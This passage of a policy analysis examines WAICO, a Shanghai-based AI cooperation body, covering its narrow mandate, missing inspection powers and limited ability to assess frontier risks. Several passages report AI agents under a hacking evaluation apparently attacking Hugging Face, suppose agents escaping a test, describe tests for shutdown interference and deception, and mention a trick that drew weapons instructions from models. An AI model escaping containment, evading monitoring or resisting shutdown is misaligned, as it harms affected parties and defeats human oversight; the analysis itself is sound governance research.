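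Caster's account would be supported if members copied distinctive parts of TC260's framework, such as its way of classifying risks, into their laws and guidelines soon after their officials attended WAICO courses. Similar proposals from members at ITU or ISO would support his claim about other forums. General phrases like "human-centric AI" would prove little, because almost every government uses them. Researchers would also need a baseline, since Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed AI laws in late 2025, before WAICO existed, and only later changes to those laws could count as evidence.

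Contracts and technical settings would help test Blablová's account. They would show which governments run public services on Chinese models, and whether those governments keep the safety settings and tests the supplier recommends.

The most informative cases are countries with only one of the two influences. If a WAICO member whose government relies on American models began to write Chinese-style rules, training and networks would be the likelier explanation. If a country outside WAICO began to write such rules after adopting Chinese models, the technology would be the likelier cause. Even these comparisons could mislead, because governments that already agree with China are more likely both to join WAICO and to buy Chinese systems.

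### Influence over norms and oversight

Influence over norms can be a serious form of power. Whoever writes a safety test decides which dangers regulators look for and how much risk they accept. If WAICO's test had allowed models to break into 50 networks instead of ten, the developer's model in the hospital example would have passed at the first attempt, and many other dangerous models might have passed in every country that used the test.

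That power is still different from oversight. A weak test affects what laboratories find, but WAICO learns nothing about any developer from it. Critics can object to the norms WAICO spreads without claiming that it supervises anyone.

A standard would give WAICO an oversight power if WAICO ran the conformity assessment itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) does something similar for medicines through a process called prequalification. Manufacturers that want to supply UN agencies and other large buyers can submit data on a medicine and have their factories inspected by the WHO, which publishes a list of the medicines that meet its standards. It can also remove a medicine from the list. Manufacturers don't have to apply, but they can lose access to important buyers if their medicines aren't listed.

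WAICO could build a similar list of AI models if its Council approved the scheme and members agreed to buy from the list. It would then verify developers' claims and review their compliance, and it could enforce its standards to a limited extent by removing models from the list. It would need its own testers or contracts with laboratories that answered to it, and neither appears in the published summaries. It would also have to show that it could fail a Chinese model, since companies from its host country would probably be among the first to apply.

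## Whether the organization could assess frontier AI risks

WAICO could probably study frontier AI risks using published research and models that anyone can download, but it has no reported right to information that only developers hold. Assessing these risks requires a mandate, technical expertise, information from developers, and coverage of the most important systems. WAICO has a limited but usable mandate and could borrow experts from China, but it is much weaker on information and coverage.

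### The mandate

Assessing a risk takes less authority than certifying a product, because developers do not have to pass a test. Article 3 does not mention assessment, but a working group on scientific cooperation could still collect studies on loss of control of AI and summarize them for member governments, which would be free to ignore the summary.

This work would fit the role that Chinese officials describe. Liu Bin, the assistant foreign minister, wants WAICO to be a platform for "enhancing mutual trust, building consensus, and deepening cooperation" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Governments are more likely to agree on how to respond to a danger if they accept the same evidence about it.

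One objection is that the UN Scientific Panel already does this work. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026), so the Panel has no duty to consider its findings. Magliveras thinks the UN might bring WAICO into its Global Dialogue if WAICO produced binding rules on AI. The Panel might consider a good scientific report from WAICO sooner than that, since it works from existing research.

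### The Action Plan of 2025

The organizers of the World AI Conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the day Li proposed the new organization. Most of the plan's safety proposals are in the tenth of its 13 points (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025, official English text). That point calls for timely risk assessment, "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", sharing information on safety risks and threats, and work on emergency response. It also suggests managing AI by category and level of risk, and tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

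Two other points involve safety checks. Under the ninth, public bodies would regularly assess the AI systems they use in services such as healthcare and transport. The twelfth encourages leading AI countries to support developing countries in several ways, including by building platforms for recognizing each other's safety assessments. Kenya, for example, could rely on a Malaysian laboratory's tests instead of paying for its own.

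The plan does not mention WAICO. The institutions it names are the UN, its Panel and Dialogue, and the established standards bodies. Most of its safety proposals begin with "we need to" and do not specify which government or organization would act on them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organization, made the same observation about the whole plan and added that it came out under the conference's name, not directly from the central government.

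This omission is weak evidence about WAICO's role. The organization had no treaty or members in July 2025, so the drafters could hardly have given it tasks.

### The Chair's Statement of 2026

A year later, the organizers knew what the founding agreement contained. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), as published by Jiemian, has 15 points and a closing passage on WAICO, which was an obvious place to give the organization a safety role. The table compares the statement with the Action Plan.

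| Safety work | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 Chair's Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A risk testing and evaluation system | Technical monitoring, with no mention of a testing system |
| Recognition between countries | Safety assessments | Standards |
| Sharing information | Safety risks and threats, and best practices | Best practices |
| Emergencies | Emergency response | Risk warning, crisis management and emergency response |
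| Frontier models | Not mentioned | Prudent development, guardrails and safe deployment |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | Limits on what agents may decide, tracing of their behaviour and risk alerts |
| Task for WAICO | None | None |

The 2026 statement is more specific about the dangers but less so about how to test for them. It also calls for AI that "always remains under human control" but proposes no way to check this.

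The closest thing to risk assessment in the passage on WAICO is a promise to strengthen developing countries' capacity in "innovation, application and governance". A course that taught Zambian or Cambodian officials to evaluate models would fit that description, but the officials would then assess models for their own governments.

The chair's statement leaves most of the work in its 15 points unassigned, so Yao (2026) is generous in presenting them as a new framework for global AI governance in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*. A chair's statement also has less authority than a treaty. Even if it had asked WAICO to test frontier models, the organization's powers would still have come from the founding agreement.

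### Chinese expertise

WAICO has no known scientific staff, so it would probably begin by borrowing experts from its members. China has the most to lend.

WAICO could reach many of China's specialists through the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association first appeared at the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025, and that July it organized the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI reported that Huo Fupeng, an official from China's economic planning agency, said there that institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". Government backing might make other WAICO members doubt the association's independence.

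Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a large research institute, have already written a method that WAICO could use. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For these dangers, the framework describes "yellow lines", which are early warning signs, and "red lines", which it defines as intolerable.

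A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it. If it is in the red zone, the developer should stop developing or deploying it. When researchers applied the framework to 18 leading models in 2025, they placed all of them in the green and yellow zones. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

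### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which comes closer to the ongoing assessment that WAICO would need. Its first edition covered the third quarter of 2025 and tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it examined cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

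Concordia's platform tracks many companies' models over time. Concordia wanted it to fix two weaknesses in the available evidence. Developers publish assessments of their own models, but they use different methods and nobody independently verifies the results. Outside researchers also test models, but usually only once, which makes trends hard to see.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, during the World AI Conference. According to its *AI Safety in China*, the main result was that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

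The rise deserves attention, but it does not mean that a disaster has become several times more likely. An index like this can go up because models have become more capable of something dangerous or because their safeguards have weakened. It also depends on which tests the researchers include and how they weight them. If version 2.0 changed the tests, that might explain part of the rise.

No source, including Concordia, describes the association, the framework or the platform as part of WAICO. Concordia launched version 2.0 in the same city three days after the signing, but the conference had hosted Chinese safety projects for years before WAICO existed.

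WAICO could ask these groups for help, and Concordia's experience with foreign models would be useful. The harder problem would be persuading others to trust the results. If Chinese testers found that an American model was dangerous and a Chinese rival was safe, the US government would suspect bias even if the testers were right. WAICO could reduce that suspicion by publishing the tests, including scientists from Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa, and letting outsiders repeat the work. But it couldn't publish everything, because a detailed test of biological risks might help someone make a weapon.

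Chips are another constraint. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that China is short of leading AI chips, including those researchers use for safety evaluation. A laboratory without enough chips for both will often train its next model rather than test someone else's.

### What outsiders can test

The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so outsiders can test it without permission.

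This allows researchers to examine the model thoroughly. They could put it in an isolated network and count how often it breaks into other machines. They could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would show what a criminal might get from it. They could also tell it they were about to shut it down and see whether it interfered, or study its internal calculations for signs that it had recognized a test. The developer would not learn the results unless the researchers published them.

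The hardware needed for testing is a serious obstacle for poorer countries. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At one byte per parameter, loading the model would take 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 15 AI chips with 192 gigabytes each, and running it would take more. A shared WAICO testing centre could therefore be more useful to most members than another set of guidelines.

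Researchers can also test many closed models, which run only on the developer's computers, by paying to use them online. They can measure what a model does and try to get around its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got around safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. But the developer can see the requests, block the account or change the model during the study. Researchers cannot remove the safeguards themselves, so they may underestimate what the model can do without them.

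### What only the developer knows

The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and much of the development process private. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the model behaved dangerously during training, or whether the developer trained it to score highly on well-known safety tests. They also cannot examine earlier versions that the developer discarded.

Internal deployment is even harder to observe. A company may use a new model for months before releasing it, for example to write software or run experiments on the next model. The risk depends on which systems the model can access and who is monitoring it. A model that can change its own monitoring software is more worrying than the same model limited to a chat window. Downloading the released version would not show what access the company had given the model internally.

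Researchers can test an open-weight model only after its release. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. If that gap has held, testing them would give WAICO a rough idea of what the best closed models could do up to a year earlier. This would help governments prepare for dangers that are about to become widespread, but the results would come too late to warn them about new ones.

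Developers could fill some of these gaps voluntarily, though many disclose little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers on information sharing, giving three a B- or better and the other six a D+ or worse. The index also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or withdrew pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous thresholds. Developers could also weaken or withdraw a voluntary promise to send test results to WAICO.

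By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary commitments that include safety testing and transparency about their models. A Chinese research institute then collected 43 examples of how signatories carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the examples fairly generic, with little detail about any one company. WAICO would learn more from a single set of full test records than from more summaries like these.

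### Which developers the signatories cover

The next table shows where some leading developers are based. A developer's home government usually has the best chance of obtaining information from it, because the developer cannot avoid that government's laws by leaving the market, as it could in a foreign country.

| Developers | Home state | Has the state signed? | Usual outside access to leading models |
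|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent, Zhipu | China | Yes | Many open-weight models, some online only |
| Sber, Yandex | Russia | Yes | Some open-weight models |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | United States | No | Mostly online only |
| Google DeepMind, part of Google | United Kingdom | No | Mostly online only |
| Mistral AI | France | No | Some open-weight models |

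WAICO's coverage is best for Chinese developers, but it could examine many of their models without a treaty because they are available for download. The treaty would add most if it gave WAICO access to Chinese companies' unreleased models and internal testing, but the published summaries contain no such provision.

Chinese regulators may soon know more about frontier models. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the government to require more capability testing before release and to tighten the rules on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, notes that China still places only modest requirements on the general-purpose models underlying AI products. Even if Schaefer is right, WAICO will learn more only if China shares the test results.

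Tighter rules could also reduce what outsiders can test. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cites media reports that China might restrict access to some open models. Schaefer adds that rising costs could push Chinese companies towards closed models, though she thinks Xi's speech showed continued support for open release. Concordia concluded in its October 2026 newsletter that China's new AI export controls would not end open-weight releases. WAICO would still be unwise to base its assessments entirely on access that a company or government can withdraw.

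Members have some influence over American developers, because those companies sell services abroad. Brazil could require test results for any model that a company offers to Brazilian customers. Malaysia hosts large data centres and could ask their operators to report big training jobs. Either government could pass the information to WAICO. A developer could avoid these requirements, however, by leaving Brazil or training its models outside Malaysia. Neither measure would reveal what a company in California does with an unreleased model on its own computers.

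### Two incidents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what these gaps mean in practice. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which it dated to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, by coincidence the day of the signing in Shanghai, but OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July. According to METR, an American research organization that investigated the incident, the agents were being tested on their hacking skills at the time.

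Nobody had to inform WAICO of the attack. The founding agreement was not in force, and the United States had not signed it. Even if it had been in force, the reported text contains no duty to disclose incidents. A member whose companies used Hugging Face could have raised the attack at a Council session, but would have had little to add to what the companies had published. The important evidence was in OpenAI's internal records, which WAICO had no right to obtain.

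Suppose that China and Brazil are both WAICO members, and that AI agents at a laboratory in Hangzhou escape from a similar test and break into a Brazilian software company's servers. The laboratory notices after two days and shuts the agents down, but the Brazilian company knows only that someone has stolen its data.

Chinese authorities might find out quickly. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, although the rule may not cover a laboratory whose agents attacked someone else. The authorities would then have to decide whether to tell Brazil. They might do so to prevent further damage, or keep quiet to protect a leading company from embarrassment.

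International law might require a warning. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to cyberattacks. If it applied here, China would have to warn Brazil but might not tell WAICO.

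If Brazil suspected the laboratory, it could ask for a discussion in the Council, where China would be present to respond. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the developer's home state had no seat. But China could decline to provide the laboratory's records, and the Secretariat has no reported authority to investigate. Brazil might prefer to approach Beijing privately, particularly if it wanted compensation more than publicity.

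A duty to report such incidents would need a new agreement, which could be modeled on the one for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries an accident may affect. WAICO's members could agree on something similar for AI systems that escape control and threaten another country. If China joined the agreement, it would have to report the Hangzhou case. The United States would have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack only if it joined too, so the members would have good reason to open the agreement to states outside WAICO.

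## Why the mandate stops at cooperation

Respect for national sovereignty, the most obvious explanation for WAICO's lack of oversight powers, is not sufficient, because China has accepted intrusive inspections under another treaty. Three other possible explanations each account for part of the mandate: members wanted access to AI more than supervision of it, light duties made recruitment easier, and China left the harder questions to the UN and to talks with Washington. A further reason is that oversight would have fallen mainly on Chinese companies, since the United States is not a member.

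### Stated reasons and inferred motives

Chinese officials have often explained what WAICO is for, but they are not known to have explained publicly why it cannot monitor or inspect anyone, so any explanation of these limits is partly inference.

| Explanation | What Chinese officials or state media have said | What observers must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Countries should respect each other's sovereignty | That this principle ruled out oversight powers |
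| Development and access | WAICO answers the call of the Global South | That oversight would have got in the way of this aim |
| Ease of recruitment | Joining brings no "unnecessary constraints" | That China kept the duties light to win signatures |
| Division of labour | The UN is the main channel for AI governance | That China reserved frontier risks for talks with Washington |

The middle column is good evidence of how China wants others to see WAICO. The inferences need support from elsewhere, such as China's conduct under other treaties.

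### The sovereignty principle

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes this principle. It calls on countries that supply AI products and services abroad to "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws." China also opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs.

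This sentence is about suppliers. It supports Kenya's right, for example, to regulate an American or Chinese company selling a chatbot there. It does not mention international inspectors. Elsewhere in the same text, China backs a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and supports UN discussions on creating "an international institution to govern AI". So in 2023 the Chinese government saw no contradiction between sovereignty and an international body with some governing role, though it did not specify what that body could do.

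The nearest available wording for the founding agreement is a summary. SESEC describes WAICO as "respecting national sovereignty and civilizational diversity", but Magliveras reports no such clause. SESEC also writes that WAICO upholds the UN Charter's principles as well as its purposes. Those principles include the sovereign equality of states and a ban on UN intervention in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, so the agreement may protect sovereignty through the Charter even if it has no separate clause on it.

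The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) linked sovereignty to coordination more directly. In the passage that Geopolitechs reproduces, they plan to coordinate AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". Several SCO members have signed the WAICO agreement.

Michael Caster, in the CEIAS collection, sees a different purpose in such language. He argues that "cyber sovereignty", China's term for a state's authority over its own digital affairs, protects state control of information from human rights law. The week WAICO launched, China presented a paper at the UN that again promoted cyber sovereignty and each state's freedom to choose its own AI technology. If Caster is right, China would object most to an outside body that judged censorship or surveillance. A check on whether a model could escape human control would threaten China's control of information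 much less.

### From sovereignty to no oversight

The sovereignty argument is that oversight requires outside access to information that a state or its companies control, and that such access violates sovereignty unless the state consents. On this view, an organization that respects sovereignty cannot oversee anyone.

The conclusion does not follow, because the second step rules out only oversight that a state has not agreed to. A state that accepts inspectors by treaty has consented to them, and making treaties is part of what sovereign states do. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, made this point in 1923. Germany had closed the Kiel Canal to a ship carrying munitions to Poland, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. The court held that the treaty did not take away Germany's sovereignty, because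 the right to make such commitments was "an attribute of State sovereignty".

The first step is also too broad. Scientists can assess AI risks from published research without access to anything secret.

A defender of the argument could reply that consent means less when an organization makes decisions by vote. A government might join WAICO for the training courses and later find that two-thirds of the Council wanted to inspect its laboratories. This is a good reason to refuse a vague power that the Council could expand, but a weaker reason to refuse a treaty article that specifies exactly what inspectors may see.

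### Chemical weapons inspections in China

China has accepted articles of that kind in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the convention.

China declares its relevant chemical plants to the OPCW, including commercial ones. Inspectors visit some of these plants, compare the declarations with the equipment and records they find, and may take samples. They have carried out hundreds of inspections in China. They also visit sites where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War.

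Beyond these routine visits, the convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the rules. The suspected state cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection they consider abusive. China accepted this duty, though it is largely untested because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

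A 1993 incident helps explain what China objects to. Before the convention was in force, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it and eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port, which found none. The Chinese government demanded an apology and did not get one. In 1997 it accepted inspections under the convention, which applied equally to the United States.

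China has been more reluctant to punish states. In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. China voted against the suspension. Its record suggests that it can accept monitoring and verification while resisting enforcement, so sovereignty alone doesn't explain why WAICO lacks all three.

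### Secrets and reciprocity

One reply is that AI inspections would expose far more than chemical weapons inspections do. OPCW inspectors mostly need to know whether particular substances are present. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to chemicals on the convention's lists.

AI inspections are harder to narrow in this way. Testers might need weeks of use and records of how the developer trained a model to find out whether it deceives its operators. Anyone who copied the model's parameters would have the product. A list of successful attacks on its safeguards would be valuable to criminals, and to intelligence agencies if a government also used the model.

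Recent disputes illustrate these fears. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Officials in Washington debated whether Chinese companies had built their models by copying capabilities from American ones. Governments with such suspicions are unlikely to welcome inspectors from each other's laboratories.

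Secrecy is a strong argument against full inspections, but it doesn't rule out smaller duties. A government could report that an AI agent had escaped from a test without revealing how the developer built the agent. Inspectors could test a model on the developer's computers and take away only the results. Secrecy therefore cannot explain why WAICO's reported functions omit even a yearly count of serious incidents.

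Reciprocity explains more about why WAICO has no inspection powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave China the same rights over American chemical plants that it gave the United States over Chinese ones. WAICO inspectors would have examined Alibaba and DeepSeek but not OpenAI or Google. China would have shared secrets with dozens of governments and received little in return, since few of them have a leading developer to inspect. This motive is inferred, but it fits both China's acceptance of chemical inspections and WAICO's lack of AI inspections.

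China could have proposed an inspection article that took effect only after the United States joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and neither China nor the United States has done so. An inspection article with a similar condition might have remained unused for decades, but it would have shown that China was willing in principle to accept inspections.

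### Development and access

In public, China has most consistently said that it created WAICO because developing countries asked for help. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes an institute's account of the Chinese approach, which combines sovereign equality with priority for development. According to the institute, China has told the UN that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era and that a few developed countries must not dictate the rules for AI.

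Many signatories have good reasons to agree. Six of them belong to RCC, a communications body that wants AI rules to take account of countries still building their digital capacity. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO attracts members because it might give them AI capabilities. She observes that it treats safety and governance partly as a matter of distributing those capabilities to states that lack them. She also argues that abrupt changes in US policy, including short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, make China look like a more predictable partner.

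In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) expects China to use WAICO to expand its network of AI cooperation centres, which includes one in Shanghai for the BRICS countries and another run with Laos. For a ministry in Vientiane or Lusaka, extra places at such a centre might be worth more than the right to read an inspection report on a model it may never use.

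However, a wish for access does more to explain why the agreement includes cooperation than why it leaves out oversight. The IAEA both helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects them, and some governments accepted the inspections partly to get the technology. Countries that import AI also have an interest in oversight, because they depend on systems they did not build and often cannot examine.

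China's statements do not put development ahead of safety. In the 2023 Initiative, China asked countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Xiao points out that Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his July 2026 speech to AI safety. Something other than a general preference for development must explain why monitoring, which Xi called for, did not become a function of WAICO.

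According to the institute that China Policy cites, WAICO's functions include coordinating how members classify the risks of large models and how they respond to AI attacks across borders. Magliveras reports neither function. If WAICO takes them up, it will show that a development-focused organization can also work on frontier risks, though the coordination could remain voluntary.

### Ease of recruitment

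China had a clear incentive to keep the duties light. It had promoted the organization for almost a year, but Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reported on the day of the signing that no country had formally announced its membership before then. Requiring inspections would have made partners harder to find. The agreement drew 29 signatures that day and eight more within about two weeks, as this explanation would predict.

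China may once have had larger plans for the organization. *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, a 2025 commentary by Xu, described a rapid response unit, tools for dealing with failures of autonomous systems, and a fund financed by a royalty on commercial AI revenue. None of these appears in the published summaries of the agreement. China may have dropped them to make joining easier. But Xu was writing an opinion article for state media and may have presented hopes as plans. Even a response unit would not necessarily have had power over members.

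States sometimes join treaties that impose heavy duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, nearly every country in the world. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, so states that stay out lose some trade. WAICO has little to withhold from outsiders, since anyone can already download many of the leading Chinese models. Because there is no penalty for staying out, China had more need to keep members' duties light.

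Light duties have also had mixed results in attracting signatories. Only ten African states signed on the first day, which Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, calls surprising given China's perceived influence in Africa. Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines are not among the named signatories, and Hárs cannot explain why Thailand is absent despite its close relations with China.

Hárs believes that political and economic ties explain much of the membership. He thinks Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice because they owe China for large infrastructure projects. If so, they might have signed a more demanding treaty too, and the light duties mattered less to their decision. He offers no direct evidence that debt was decisive, and both governments could have joined because they wanted the training and technology. Earlier drafts of the agreement would be better evidence because they would show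 whether China removed a reporting duty after other governments objected, but no draft has become public.

### The UN as the main channel

In its 2025 Action Plan, China called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. This fits WAICO's function of promoting convergence with the UN process, and it might explain why WAICO has no authority to make global rules. But neither of the UN's AI bodies can inspect or penalize anyone, so it remains unclear who would do the overseeing.

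Basu instead expects China to build agreement among developing countries inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate their positions at the UN. China has already worked this way. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia now chair a group on AI capacity-building that includes 80 countries and UN entities.

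This account explains the mandate well. Governments that want to vote together need regular meetings and agreed language, but not inspectors, who might cause quarrels among them. The account is still an inference about China's aims, and Basu made it two months before the agreement was signed.

The strategy may also achieve less than China hopes. WAICO's 37 named signatories are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, so they would need many allies to win a UN vote. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. The signatures have made that judgement partly out of date, but a government can join for practical help without sharing China's view of how states should govern AI.

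### The talks with Washington

China and the United States are home to most of the leading developers, so a channel between them could carry information that WAICO cannot obtain. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI. According to Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, the two governments had last held such talks in May 2024.

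After another summit in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

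By early October, the dialogue had produced the incident channel and a commitment to keep talking. The two governments had not announced common safety tests, a duty to report incidents or any form of inspection. No results are known from the exchange due by November.

The channel could still become important. Before the September announcement, Xiao suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and moving towards more formal crisis communication. She also listed pre-release testing, evaluation methods and incident reporting as subjects the two sides might agree on. An international oversight body would deal with the same subjects, but China may prefer to discuss them with the one government that has comparable secrets to protect.

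China probably did not design WAICO around these talks, because Li proposed the organization ten months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold them. The prospect of a dialogue could have influenced the final text, but Xiao wrote in September 2026 that the Chinese government had still not published a clear agenda for the dialogue. Talks between two governments also would not meet the needs of WAICO's other members. If an escaped AI agent damaged a bank in Indonesia, the Indonesian government would not be part of the talks and would have no right to what the two governments had learned.

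### The most likely combination

Reciprocity and the need to attract members best explain the mandate's limits. China had little reason to offer access to its companies while American developers remained outside, and most of the other signatories had more to gain from technology than from oversight. The talks with Washington look more like a later opportunity than part of the original design.

The evidence for this combination is circumstantial, but China's future conduct could test it. If China agreed to detailed incident reports with the United States but refused the same duty in WAICO, reciprocity would be a stronger explanation. If it refused both, it would more likely object to outside scrutiny in general. If other WAICO members proposed a reporting duty and China accepted it, the limits would look more like a way to get the organization started.

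### Whether the limits are a defect

Some scientists and commentators supported WAICO before it had any agreed powers. In late 2025, the journal *Nature* published *China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage*. According to China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, the article argued that China's commitment to regulating AI made it well suited to lead internationally. It called for other governments to "get on board" with WAICO.

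The case for engagement does not depend on WAICO having strong powers. A government that joins can influence the organization's habits early, and a weak mandate makes joining less risky. But the paper's confidence was based on China's domestic regulation, and WAICO has no reported power to apply such rules to anyone. The paper predates the agreement, so it could not have defended the agreement's limits.

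Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, replied that governments should expect "China first, not safety first". He and his colleagues used a simple, well-known trick to get models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give instructions for making weapons and drugs. He wrote that OpenAI had blocked it long before. He also quoted an expert commentary, published with a Chinese safety framework, that presented the framework as a way to win international trust so that Chinese AI could expand abroad.

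Wanting to win trust is compatible with real safety work, since a company that wants foreign customers has a reason to make its product safe. Colville's tests are better evidence. They covered only a few models, which developers have since replaced, but they show that extensive regulation does not guarantee effective safeguards.

His criticism also makes it harder to say what WAICO should become. If Chinese models have serious weaknesses, independent tests would be valuable, and WAICO's inability to require them is a defect. But people who distrust the Chinese government would probably oppose giving an organization in Shanghai the power to require them.

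Guterres judged WAICO by a different standard. Xinhua quoted him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and reported that he described WAICO as a natural development of China's 2023 Initiative. Hárs wrote that Guterres avoided explicitly endorsing the organization. The two accounts are compatible, because Guterres could speak favorably of WAICO's origins without asking other states to join. If representation is the main aim, weak powers are a minor fault compared with the absence of so many governments.

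Basu worries more about the norms China might spread through WAICO than about what WAICO cannot inspect. He believes China wants global rules that favour state control over individual freedom, and that giving WAICO stronger powers could make that problem worse. He would rather see developing countries shape AI rules through the UN, with protection for human rights as well as help with development.
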